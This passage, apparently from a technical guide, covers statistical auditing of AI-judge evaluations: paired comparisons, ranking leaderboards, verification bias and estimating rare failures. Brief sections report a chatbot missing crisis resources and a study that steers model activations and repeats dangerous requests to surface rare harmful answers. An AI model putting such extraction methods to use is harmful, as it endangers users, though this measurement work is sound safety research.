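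Their synthetic data also show that an interval that allows looking at any time is wider than one computed once at the end. After 10,000 outputs and about 2,000 audits, the confidence sequence was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 for the single interval. Since widths shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, the confidence sequence would need about two and a half times as much data to match the single interval. An evaluator who has already decided to use the whole budget gains nothing from the wider interval.

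### Tasks that come in clusters

Benchmark tasks often come in groups, such as ten bugs from the same software repository. An agent that understands the repository tends to solve many of them, and one that can't install it fails them all. Ten related tasks therefore give less information about the agent's general ability than ten unrelated ones.

Clustering doesn't affect a confidence interval for the pool average if the evaluator selects individual outputs for audit at random, because the outcomes are fixed and only the selection of outputs varies. Clustering does matter if the evaluator audits whole repositories together or wants to estimate the average for the wider population.

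Suppose the 10,000 transcripts in the running example come from 100 repositories with 100 tasks each, and outcomes within a repository have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the pool average around the population average is then about six times as large as it would be for independent tasks (1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95). The population interval under Neyman quotas widens from ±2.5 to ±3.2 points. Auditing all 10,000 transcripts would still leave an interval of ±2.2 points, which can only be narrowed by adding more repositories.

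To compute the wider interval, the evaluator subtracts the estimate from each output's residual-corrected term and adds up the differences within each repository. The evaluator then estimates the variance from how much these totals differ between repositories, so the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000. With only a few repositories, a normal interval is again too narrow.

Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 repositories. When they treated the 400 tasks as independent, they found at least one false difference in 18.8% of runs, although the target was 5%. When they used the repository as the unit of analysis, the rate was 3.5%.

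## Comparing and ranking several models

Evaluators often need to choose between agents. Suppose a developer runs a new agent on the same 10,000 tasks as the agent in the running example, which is now the old agent:

| | Old agent | New agent | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 76.0% | 75.0% | −1.0 |
| False passes | 800 | 500 | |
| False fails | 240 | 340 | |
| Average residual (points) | −5.6 | −1.6 | +4.0 |
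| True pass rate | 70.4% | 73.4% | +3.0 |

The judge scores the old agent 1 point higher than the new one, but the new agent is actually 3 points better. The judge overrates both agents, the old one by 5.6 points, which is 4 points more than the new one. Subtracting 5.6 points from both scores would leave the agents in the wrong order, so each agent needs its own residual correction.

Ameur and colleagues similarly prove that scores corrected using shared error rates rank two agents wrongly whenever the remaining bias favours the worse agent by more than the true gap between them. In their simulation with four agents, this correction never produced the right order in 250 attempts.

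### Auditing the same tasks

Let R₁ and R₂ be the residuals of the old and new agents on the same task. The true difference between the agents is the judge's difference plus the average of R₂ − R₁. The precision of the comparison therefore depends on

Var(R₂ − R₁) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) − 2 Cov(R₁, R₂).

If the evaluator draws a separate random sample of 500 tasks for each agent, the covariance does not affect the standard error of the difference. The residual variances are 0.1009 and 0.0837, and the standard error is 1.87 points.

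Now suppose the evaluator audits both agents on the same 500 tasks. A judge often makes the same mistake about both agents, for example because it misreads an ambiguous instruction. Suppose it does so on 520 of the 10,000 tasks and never makes opposite errors. The shared errors cancel, which leaves 840 tasks on which the judge is wrong about exactly one agent. The variance of R₂ − R₁ is then 0.084 − 0.040² = 0.0824, and the standard error falls to 1.25 points. With separately drawn tasks, the evaluator would need about 1,055 audits per agent to reach the same standard error.

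A paired comparison can show that one agent is better even when the agents' separate intervals overlap. With 500 audits each, the typical 95% intervals are 67.7–73.1% for the old agent and 70.9–75.9% for the new one. The paired interval for the difference is 0.5 to 5.5 points, so the evaluator can conclude that the new agent is better.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise only if the judge's errors on the two agents tend to go in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, pairing makes no difference, and if they tend to go in opposite directions, it makes the comparison less precise.

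### Choosing tasks for a comparison

An audit rule designed for one agent can lead to auditing the wrong tasks when comparing two. Ao and colleagues derive the rule that minimises the main part of the variance of the estimated difference. It sets the audit probability proportional to √v, subject to the audit floor and the upper limit of one, where v is the average of (R₂ − R₁)² among tasks that look alike before the audit.

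Suppose that on tasks with vague instructions, the judge is wrong about each agent 60% of the time, but usually about both in the same way, so it is wrong about exactly one agent on only 20% of these tasks. On tasks with long tool logs, it is wrong about each agent 30% of the time and never about both, so it is wrong about exactly one on 60%. The rule for the difference audits the long-log tasks 1.7 times as often as the vague ones, whereas an evaluator who added the two agents' error rates would audit the vague tasks 1.4 times as often as the long-log ones.

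With more than two models, the best audits also depend on which comparisons are still undecided. Ao and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, using 2,039 published human preferences between the responses of six language models. Under each auditing rule, judgments were collected one at a time until a model could be identified as within 5 points of the best. A human judgment cost one unit and a judge score cost 0.01 units.

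| How the rule picks the next judgment | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Neyman-style allocation from judge scores | 1,539 |
| Expected narrowing of an open comparison, without judge scores | 1,133 |
| Expected narrowing of an open comparison, with judge scores | 1,098 |

The rule needed 3% fewer judgments when it used the judge's scores to settle open comparisons. The Neyman-style rule needed 36% more judgments than ignoring the judge did, because it used judgments to reduce variance in comparisons that no longer mattered.

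Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they ranked the 19 question-answering systems from their other tests, which had all answered the same 1,000 questions. Sampling methods with a lower error for individual systems were sometimes worse at picking the best system. A ranking depends on the errors in the estimated differences between systems, and those errors depend on how much the audited samples overlap.

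Suppose the evaluator chooses audits for each of the two agents from that agent's own judge scores. This cuts each agent's standard error by 20% but gives two unrelated sets of tasks. The standard error of the difference is then 1.50 points, compared with 1.25 for the less refined paired audit. The evaluator would pick the worse agent about 2.3% of the time instead of 0.8%, even though the estimate for each agent would be more precise.

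### One label for several outputs

Paired audits of two agents normally require two verdicts per task, because an expert has to read each agent's transcript. If the expert instead records the correct answer to the task, such as the refund a customer is owed, that one label can be used to score every agent's output.

Running an agent on a task and judging its output costs c, and an audit costs C. Comparing K agents therefore costs K(c + C) per task if each output needs its own audit, and Kc + C if one audit provides a reference label for all of them. For four agents, with c at $0.01 and C at $0.20, the cost per task is $0.84 with separate audits and $0.24 with a shared label. Ao and colleagues prove that sharing can reduce the cost of finding the best agent even if the judge is useless and the agents' outcomes are unrelated.

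Agents can share a label only if it is defined independently of their outputs. An expert's verdict that one reply was polite can't be used to score another agent's reply, and a preference between two responses applies only to that pair. Switching to shared labels to save money may also change what the evaluation measures. For example, a shared label for the correct refund can't be used to check whether the agent's message was rude.

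Ao and colleagues tested shared labels on BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card. Four combinations of model and prompt predicted the intent of 385 questions, with accuracies of 86.0%, 86.8%, 94.8% and 91.4%. The evaluator then obtained correct labels until it could identify a combination with accuracy within 1 percentage point of the best. The table shows averages over 400 repetitions, where each label costs one unit and each prediction costs 0.01 units.

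| Questions labelled | Labels needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions from all 385 | 222 | 237 |
| Random questions on which predictions differ | 28 | 43 |
| Questions chosen adaptively among those | 24 | 39 |

All four combinations gave the same prediction on 338 of the questions. Labeling only the other 47 produced most of the reduction in labels, and adaptation reduced the number a little more. Every run chose a combination within 1 point of the best.

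### Why the evaluator can skip unanimous answers

The evaluator can safely give 338 questions no chance of an audit, despite the rule that every audit probability must be above zero, because their contribution to the comparison is already known. If two systems give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong whatever the correct label is, so the difference in their outcomes is zero.

The same shortcut, assuming that unanimous answers are correct, would bias an estimate of a single system's accuracy. The accuracies imply that the weakest combination made 54 errors, and at least seven of these must be on unanimous questions, where all four were wrong. The shortcut would therefore overrate every combination by the same amount, at least 1.8 points, so their ranking would not change.

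Estimating accuracy from only the disputed questions would be far worse. The best combination made 20 errors, so at most 20 unanimous answers were wrong. The weakest combination made at least 34 of its errors on the 47 disputed questions, so it was right on at most 28% of them, compared with 86% overall.

When comparing two models, auditors can skip items where both give the same short answer. But two agents' transcripts of the same customer request will almost never match word for word, and matching judge scores don't justify skipping the audit, because the judge can pass both transcripts and be wrong about one.

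### Choosing the best system with PP-LUCB

When each verdict scores only one output, the evaluator also has to decide which system to run next. Judge scores alone can't guarantee the right choice, so any reliable procedure must include audits. Ao and colleagues propose PP-LUCB (Prediction-Powered Lower and Upper Confidence Bound), which uses most of its runs on the systems still in contention.

1. The evaluator runs every system once on a random task. The judge scores each output, and the evaluator audits it with a probability equal to the audit floor.
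2. For each system, the evaluator computes the residual-corrected average and a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the evaluator looks.
3. The system with the highest estimate is the *leader*. Among the others, the one whose interval reaches highest is the *challenger*.
4. If the leader's lower limit is above every other system's upper limit, the evaluator stops and chooses the leader.
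5. Otherwise, the evaluator runs the leader and the challenger, each on a fresh task. After seeing each task and its judge score, the evaluator sets an audit probability no lower than the floor, records it and flips a coin with that probability. Heads means an audit.
6. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the evaluator also runs every system once, so that no system is written off after an unlucky start. The procedure then returns to step 2.

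The challenger need not have the second-highest estimate. Suppose the leader's interval is 70–76%, a well-tested rival's is 69–73%, and a barely tested system's is 60–78%. The barely tested system is the challenger because its true score could be as high as 78%, which would make it the best.

If all the intervals contain the true rates when the procedure stops, the leader is the best system. The evaluator sets the intervals so that the probability that at least one misses its true rate is at most δ, such as 5%. This guarantee holds for any audit rule, as long as the evaluator records the audit probabilities and keeps them above the floor.

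PP-LUCB doesn't use two of the savings above. Each run uses a fresh task, so there are no paired audits. It also requires the separate intervals not to overlap, which is stricter than requiring the interval for the difference to exclude zero.

### How PP-LUCB performed

In the March 2026 version of the paper, Ao and colleagues reported that Neyman-style auditing cut PP-LUCB's total cost by about 48–50% compared with uniform auditing in synthetic tests. In a separate test with real language models that classified support tickets, PP-LUCB chose the best option in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by about 90%. The perfect record is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

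The November 2026 version includes a much less favourable test. Ao and colleagues simulated four systems with true pass rates of 70%, 65%, 55% and 50%, a floor of 5% and actual audit rates of 10% or 40%, depending on the task. None of 1,000 PP-LUCB runs stopped within 2,000 rounds. The intervals always contained the true values, but by the end they were on average 11 times as wide as the full 0–100% scale.

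The formula for the interval's width causes this. With a minimum audit rate of 5%, one audited error could count as much as 20 outputs, and the formula allows for swings that large on every run, even though the actual audit rates were higher. By the same formula, distinguishing the best system from one 5 points worse would take more than 10 million runs of each. The estimates were useful much earlier. After 2,000 rounds, the leading system was on average only 1.3 points worse than the best.

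Ao and colleagues also developed a faster algorithm for shared references. Given a list of statistical models that might describe the data, it finds the one that fits best, then chooses which systems to run together and when to buy a label. In a simulation with three systems, sharing labels cut the cost by 11% when the systems' outcomes were independent and by 56% when they were correlated. Deciding on each label after seeing the task and scores cost 9–14% less than labelling at a fixed rate. However, at the error rate they tested, running all three systems every time was even cheaper.

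This speed depends on the list being right. When Ao and colleagues moved the true success probabilities by 2.5 points on each kind of task, without changing any system's average, the algorithm chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 runs. They then tried a betting-style method that needs no list. It obtained a label on every round, compared each pair of systems directly, and dropped any that had clearly lost. Across 90 simulated settings, it made one wrong choice in 90,000 runs, but about 13% of the runs needed more than 20,000 rounds. An evaluator who can't justify a list of candidate models should use the slower method.

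### When verdicts arrive late

Human review takes time, so some audits are still pending when the evaluator looks at the results. Leaving these out biases the estimate if failures take longer to review, because the completed audits then contain too large a share of passes.

Ao and colleagues keep every run in the average and widen the interval to allow for the worst the pending verdicts could do. With P audits pending out of N runs and an audit floor p, they add

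P / (pN)

to each side. With 25 audits pending after 5,000 runs and a floor of 5%, this adds 10 points to each side. The guarantee survives, but the evaluator usually has to wait for the reviews before stopping.

Requesting more audits can therefore delay a decision. In another simulation with the same four systems, a reviewer needed five time units to check a failure and one to check a pass. The evaluator used a narrower betting-style interval, accepted any system within 5 points of the best, and stopped after 20,000 runs if it had not reached a decision. The table shows how many of 200 attempts reached a decision.

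| Runs per time unit | Reviewers | 40% audited | 70% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 183 | 199 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 165 | 16 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 169 |

The average review takes 2.6 time units. At 1.1 runs per time unit, auditing everything creates enough work for almost three reviewers. With only one reviewer, about 13,000 reviews were still pending at the end and no attempt reached a decision. Every attempt that did stop, under other settings, chose an acceptable system. Before setting an audit rate, an evaluator should multiply it by the number of runs per day and the average review time, then check that the reviewers can handle that much work.

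### Rank sets

A leaderboard usually gives each model a single rank, which hides how uncertain the order is. A *rank set* lists every rank that the evidence still allows. The evaluator first finds all pairs in which one model is clearly better. With K models, the set for each model runs from

1 + the number of models clearly better than it

to

K − the number of models clearly worse than it.

Suppose the new agent is clearly better than the old one, and a third agent can't be told apart from either. The new agent's rank set is 1–2, the old agent's is 2–3, and the third agent's is 1–3. An evaluator can say that a model belongs in the top five if its whole rank set lies between 1 and 5.

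The intervals for the differences between models must all hold at once, because one false ordering can make several rank sets wrong. Ten models give 45 pairs. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among them widens each interval by two thirds, from 1.96 standard errors on each side to 3.26. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the joint distribution of all the differences, which accounts for the scores they share. The resulting intervals are slightly narrower, about 3.16 standard errors on each side for ten models measured independently and with equal precision.

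Rank sets on real leaderboards can be very wide. In October 2026, Sargent and colleagues looked at the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. The top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29, and the sets for the top five models contained 27 ranks on average.

### When the platform chooses which models to compare

Sites like Arena choose which two models to show for each prompt, often using earlier votes. They may favour closely matched pairs, new models or strong models that users like. This reduces the number of votes needed but creates the same problem as selective auditing, because some pairs appear much more often than others.

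Leaderboards often use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Real preferences don't fit this formula exactly, so the fitted strengths depend on how the votes are divided among the pairs. Suppose P beats Q 60% of the time, Q beats R 60% of the time and R beats P 60% of the time. If each pair gets the same number of votes, all three models tie. If 80% of the votes are between P and Q and the rest are split evenly, the fit puts P first and Q last, and collecting more votes in the same proportions won't change that ranking.

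Sargent and colleagues correct this with a method called PP-Rank. The platform picks each pair at random with a recorded probability π, and each vote gets a weight of 1/π. The platform also has a judge's predicted preferences on many prompts without votes. With full weight on the judge, the estimated rate at which model i beats model j is

average judge prediction on the unrated prompts + (1/T) Σ (Bₜ/πₜ)(Yₜ − fₜ).

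T is the number of votes, and Bₜ is 1 if prompt t went to this pair and 0 otherwise. Yₜ is the vote and fₜ is the judge's prediction of it. This formula applies residual correction, using the probability of showing a pair in place of the audit probability. PP-Rank builds the same correction into the equations for the Bradley–Terry strengths and counts every pair equally. It can also give the judge a different weight for each pair, which helps if the judge is poor at comparing two particular models or if a pair rarely appears.

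The main test used ten models' responses to about 64,000 prompts, with the average of ten judges as the prediction. A reward model, which scores how much people would like a response, supplied the votes instead of people. In each of 1,000 trials, the platform collected 10,000 votes. It picked pairs from the current top five models 90% of the time and from all ten otherwise.

| | Weighted votes alone | PP-Rank |
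|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the strengths | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average width of the rank sets | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Trials with the exact order of all ten models | 28.6% | 35.7% |

The judge reduced the squared error by 36% but narrowed the rank sets by only 10%. Even with 10,000 votes and a helpful judge, the estimated order was exactly right in little more than a third of the trials.

The weights mattered more than the judge for reliable intervals. Sargent and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for all 45 differences in strength and measured how often each interval contained the true difference. The lowest coverage was 88% for PP-Rank and 0% for PPI++, which uses the judge but assumes ordinary random sampling. Under a selection rule that Arena described in 2025, the lowest coverage was 88% for PP-Rank and 17% for PPI++.

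Adaptive selection is worth this extra care when the evaluator has a specific question. In 200 trials, Sargent and colleagues tried to identify the best model with certainty. They succeeded in 38% of trials when they chose pairs uniformly and used only weighted votes. Concentrating on models that could still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

A good judge also lets the platform show expensive models less often. In a simulation with four models priced between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank with a judge that output the true preference probabilities matched the precision of weighted votes alone at 53% lower cost. The saving was 14% with a mediocre judge and close to zero with an uninformative one.

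However, the platform can't let the probability of showing a pair fall towards zero. People disagree, so even a judge that gives the true probabilities can't predict each vote. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's selection probability falls towards zero, the error in any well-behaved estimate of its win rate can't keep shrinking at the usual rate of one over the square root of the total number of votes.

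## Estimating rare failures

Safety evaluations often look for failures that occur in well under 1% of outputs, such as an agent revealing one customer's data to another. A random audit finds very few of them, so teams often use a judge to flag suspicious transcripts, and experts check only those. This shows how many flags are false alarms but gives no information about failures the judge missed.

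Suppose an evaluator has a new pool of 100,000 transcripts. The judge flags 500, of which 300 are real failures. Another 100 failures are among the 99,500 unflagged transcripts. The true failure rate is 0.40%, and the judge's *recall*, the share of real failures that it flags, is 75%. If experts check all 500 flagged transcripts and no others, they will find 300 failures whether the unflagged transcripts contain no failures or 10,000.

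### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors order a biopsy after most abnormal scans but few normal ones, so they rarely discover the cancers that a scan missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method for correcting this bias in 1983.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with 500 hypothetical patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. But each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten patients, while each biopsy after an abnormal scan represents 1.33. With these weights, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers,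 a recall of 57%.

The correction uses the importance weights from earlier sections, with the biopsy rate as the audit probability. It assumes that only the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. Doctors may violate this assumption by also considering symptoms, but an evaluator can satisfy it by picking audits at random within each group.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found the bias, unrecognised, in 26% of them.

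### How one missed failure changes the estimate

Suppose the evaluator audits 1,000 transcripts, 200 flagged and 800 unflagged. Each audited unflagged transcript represents 99,500/800, or about 124, unflagged transcripts, so each missed failure the experts find adds about 124 failures to the estimate. On average, they find 0.8 missed failures. The table assumes that the audits of flagged transcripts give the correct figure of 300 failures.

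| Missed failures found | Chance | Estimated missed failures | Estimated failure rate | Estimated recall | 95% upper limit on missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0 | 0.30% | 100% | 373 |
| 1 | 36% | 124 | 0.42% | 71% | 590 |
| 2 | 15% | 249 | 0.55% | 55% | 783 |
| 3 or more | 5% | 373 or more | 0.67% or more | 45% or less | 964 or more |

The estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 112 failures. The flagged group alone would contribute a standard error of 13. The judge still helps, because an estimate from 1,000 random audits without it would have a standard error of 199.

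When the audits find no errors, the usual confidence interval is far too narrow. The evaluator then reports about 300 ± 26 failures, although the true number is 400. This happens 45% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true number only about 55% of the time.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients. When 10% of patients had a biopsy, mostly those with high test results, nominal 95% intervals for the test's accuracy covered the truth 77% of the time. Giving 60% of patients a biopsy raised coverage to 93%. But coverage fell to 67% when the same number of biopsies were so heavily concentrated on high results that the biopsies almost never found a missed cancer. Many audits therefore don't make the interval reliable if hardly any of them find a missed failure.

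### When the audits find no missed failures

An evaluator who finds no missed failures can still report an upper limit on their rate. If a share r of the unflagged transcripts are failures, the chance that n random audits find none is about e^(−rn). This chance is about 5% when rn is 3, so the evaluator can rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*. With 800 audits, the limit is 0.375%, or 373 missed failures.

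The limit assumes that experts recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only a share d, the limit rises to 3/(dn). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses this reasoning to plan reviews of benchmark transcripts. It recommends about 75 clean transcripts to rule out a violation rate above 5% when human reviewers catch 80% of violations, and about 120 when an automated scanner catches half. In the example, if experts catch 80% of failures, the upper limit on missed failures rises to 466.

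An upper limit on all failures also has to allow for error in the flagged group. One safe method gives each group half of the 5% error rate. The limits are then 326 flagged failures and 459 unflagged ones, or 785 in total. This total is nearly twice the true number of failures, but the range up to 785 includes the true number, unlike 300 ± 26.

A stricter limit requires many more audits. To show that the judge missed fewer than about 100 failures, the evaluator needs to audit 3,000 unflagged items and find no failures. Even if the judge had missed only 20, the audits would find at least one of them 46% of the time, and the evaluator couldn't make the claim.

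### Dividing the audits

Neyman allocation divides audits between groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. This product is 500 × 0.49 = 245 for the flagged group and 99,500 × 0.032 ≈ 3,153 for the unflagged group, so the flagged group should get only 72 of the 1,000 audits. But 0.032 is roughly the square root of the miss rate, which the audits are supposed to measure, so the evaluator has to guess that rate before allocating them.

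| Guessed number of missed failures | Flagged audits | Unflagged audits | Standard error if the true number is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 437 | 563 | 133 |
| 10 | 197 | 803 | 112 |
| 100 | 72 | 928 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 976 | 112 |

A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction raises the standard error by only 5%. A guess of zero is dangerous, however, because the formula would then assign no audits to the unflagged group until experts had checked every flagged item. A small pilot can easily lead to that guess, since a sample of 100 unflagged items contains no failures 90% of the time.

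Proportional quotas work poorly here, although they are a good default for ordinary pass rates. They assign 5 audits to the flagged group and give a standard error of 148.

Even the best split barely improves on 200/800, because missed failures are so rare. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how rarity affects the number of random labels needed to measure recall. To estimate a recall of R with a standard error of w, when a share ε of outputs are real failures, the evaluator needs about

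R(1 − R) / (w²ε)

random audits. With a recall of 75% and a failure rate of 0.4%, a standard error of 5 points takes 18,750 audits. If failures were ten times rarer, it would take 187,500. By contrast, the judge's overall accuracy is 99.7%, and 30 random audits would measure that with a standard error of 1 point. High accuracy is therefore easy to establish but says little about how many failures the judge misses.

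### Subdividing the unflagged transcripts

The evaluator can make missed failures easier to find by running a second judge that flags more readily. Suppose it flags 2,000 of the 99,500 transcripts that the first judge didn't flag, and these contain 80 of the 100 missed failures. With the best split of 1,000 audits, the standard error falls to 63. With only the first judge, reaching the same standard error would take about 2,800 audits. At one cent per call, the second judge costs about $1,000, so it is cheaper than the 1,800 extra audits if each audit costs more than about 55 cents.

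The evaluator can apply the Begg–Greenes correction to each combination of flags. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does this for three medical screening tests.

A graded risk score allows finer groups. Suppose it divides the unflagged transcripts into bands of 1,000, 4,000, 20,000 and 74,500, which contain 60, 25, 10 and 5 failures. The best allocation of audits among these bands then gives a standard error of 57.

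| Use of 1,000 audits | Standard error | Upper limit for the lowest-risk group if its audits find no failures |
|---|---|---|
| One flag, 200/800 split | 112 | 373 |
| One flag, best split | 106 | 322 |
| Second judge, best split | 63 | 426 |
| Graded score, best split | 57 | 679 |

The better methods give a more precise estimate but a weaker upper limit. They move audits away from transcripts that the judge scores as safe, and the rule of three doesn't use those scores. An evaluator who needs a guarantee should spread most audits evenly over the unflagged transcripts, while one who needs the best estimate should concentrate them where the scores indicate more risk.

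A precise estimate also depends on an accurate score. If the lowest-risk band contained 50 failures instead of 5, the standard error under the same quotas would be 116. In 80% of draws, the audits would find none of those 50 failures, and the evaluator would report a standard error of about 46.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* extends this idea by giving each output its own audit probability, based on its score. Under the square-root rule from earlier, an output with a 1% chance of failure should get ten times the audit probability of one with a 0.01% chance.

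Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, tested an adaptive version on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. In four of their datasets, non-matching pairs outnumbered matching pairs by more than 1,000 to 1. OASIS works as follows:

1. It divides the pairs into strata by similarity score and uses the scores to guess the share of matches in each.
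2. It calculates the best sampling rates from those guesses, then mixes in a little proportional sampling so that every stratum has some chance of selection.
3. It draws a pair, obtains the true label and updates the guess for that stratum.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, weighting each label by the sampling rate in force when it drew the pair.

The target was the F-measure, which combines recall with the share of predicted matches that are correct. OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for the same accuracy. Random sampling often used many labels before it found a match and could produce an estimate, and proportional stratified sampling did little better. On a dataset with equal numbers of each class, all the methods performed about the same.

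The 2020 paper extended the approach to other measures and pooled information across neighbouring strata. With 2,000 labels per dataset, the new method had or tied for the lowest error on six of seven datasets. Adapting to the labels helped little when the original scores already gave accurate probabilities.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The probability of sampling an item is proportional to

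views × (scoreᵞ + ε),

where the score comes from an existing safety model, γ controls how strongly it affects sampling, and the small constant ε keeps every viewed item eligible. A language model labels the sampled items, and human experts check its accuracy. With γ = 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of 0.5%, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations. When they made the score less informative, the estimate stayed unbiased but the interval became 27–63% wider.

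### Importance sampling and unreliable intervals

Importance sampling can lose its benefit if the model confidently misses failures. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The initial model put the probability of fraud below 1% for 39 of the 223. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals covered the true fraud rate when the evaluator labelled 2.5% of the transactions.

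| Sampling method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Uniform, with or without model predictions in the estimate | 92.1% |
| Sequential active inference | 82.0% |
| Pro-active inference | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | 63.4% |

The last three methods label more of the cases the model is unsure about. Wu and colleagues suspect that, as in the worked example, some samples contain none of the frauds the model confidently missed. All three methods already used a half-and-half mixture with uniform sampling, but their intervals were still unreliable. On the other seven datasets, where positive cases were less rare, coverage was close to 95%.

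### Rare harmful behaviour in language models

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) combined judge flags with a random sample to study Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language-model judge flagged 800 of 20,000 real conversations for possible suicide or self-injury risk. A separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80 and found that Ash had failed to provide crisis resources in three.

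The three failures are 0.38% of the flagged conversations, but this figure leaves out any failures the judge missed. Clinicians therefore also reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six contained a risk, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the failure rate across all conversations is at most about 0.50% with 95% confidence, so the random sample can't rule out as many as 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations.

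Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures. The judge flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, so the 95% interval for its recall is 54% to 100%. Dividing three failures by 0.54 gives the upper figure of 5.5. Unlike the 0.50% limit, this estimate assumes that the judge recognises risk equally well whether or not Ash handled it properly. The sample can't test that assumption because Ash handled all six conversations correctly, and it might fail because a user's indirect or coded language could mislead both Ash and the judge.

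Other researchers estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a harmful answer isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show how likely that answer was. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to the answers themselves. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

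The method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing from the original model. Rare harmful answers matter when users can repeat a request. The most likely answer from Llama 3.1 8B was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests, but 10,000 attempts at each request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

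Angell and colleagues treat an automated judge's verdict as the truth, so their method addresses the rarity of harmful answers but not the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the method would estimate a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000 for a model that is never harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares a newer sampling method with theirs but also relies on an automated judge. An evaluator could correct either estimate by auditing some of the sampled answers and adding their weighted residuals. Each residual would be multiplied by its importance weight for the audit and by its weight from the sampling method.

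### False alarms from the experts

When failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms in the verified outcomes can greatly inflate the estimated failure rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the other items as violations, the measured rate is almost twice the true rate. Missed violations matter less, because a labeller who misses 10% of them lowers the estimate by only about 10%.

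In the worked example, an expert who wrongly fails one good transcript in 1,000 would add about 99 false failures to the 100 real ones in the unflagged group. A second expert should therefore recheck every failure found there. There will typically be only one or two to reread, and correcting each false failure lowers the estimate by 124.

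## Faults in carrying out an audit and how to detect them

Wrong expert verdicts are one of several faults that can bias an estimate even when the evaluator uses the right formula. The table shows how some of these faults would affect the running example with Neyman quotas of 289 confident and 211 unsure transcripts. The true pass rate is 70.4%. Most of the biases are larger than the standard error of 1.2 points, and auditing more transcripts doesn't reduce them.

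| Fault | Average estimate | How the evaluator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers swap half of the long unsure transcripts for short ones | 71.8% | Count long transcripts among the audits |
| Experts abandon the hardest audits | 71.6% | Count unreturned audits |
| Experts see the judge's label and defer to it in a quarter of disagreements | 71.8% | Hard to detect, so hide the label |
| Experts get 5% of verdicts wrong at random | 68.4% | Repeat some audits |
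| The judge changes, but the correction doesn't | 74.4% | Rescore known cases |
| Developers tune the agent to please the judge, and the evaluator reuses old audits | 82.4% | Audit new outputs |
| The evaluator computes two estimates and reports the higher one | 71.1% | Compare the report with a dated plan |

### Audits that depart from the plan

The estimator divides by the recorded audit probability, so the record must match what reviewers did. Suppose half of the 2,000 unsure transcripts are long, and these contain 380 of the group's 520 false passes and 80 of its 200 false fails. A random draw of 211 includes about 106 long transcripts. If reviewers swap half of those for short ones, the estimate averages 71.8%, which is too high because false passes outnumber false fails by 300 among the long transcripts but by only 20 among the short ones.

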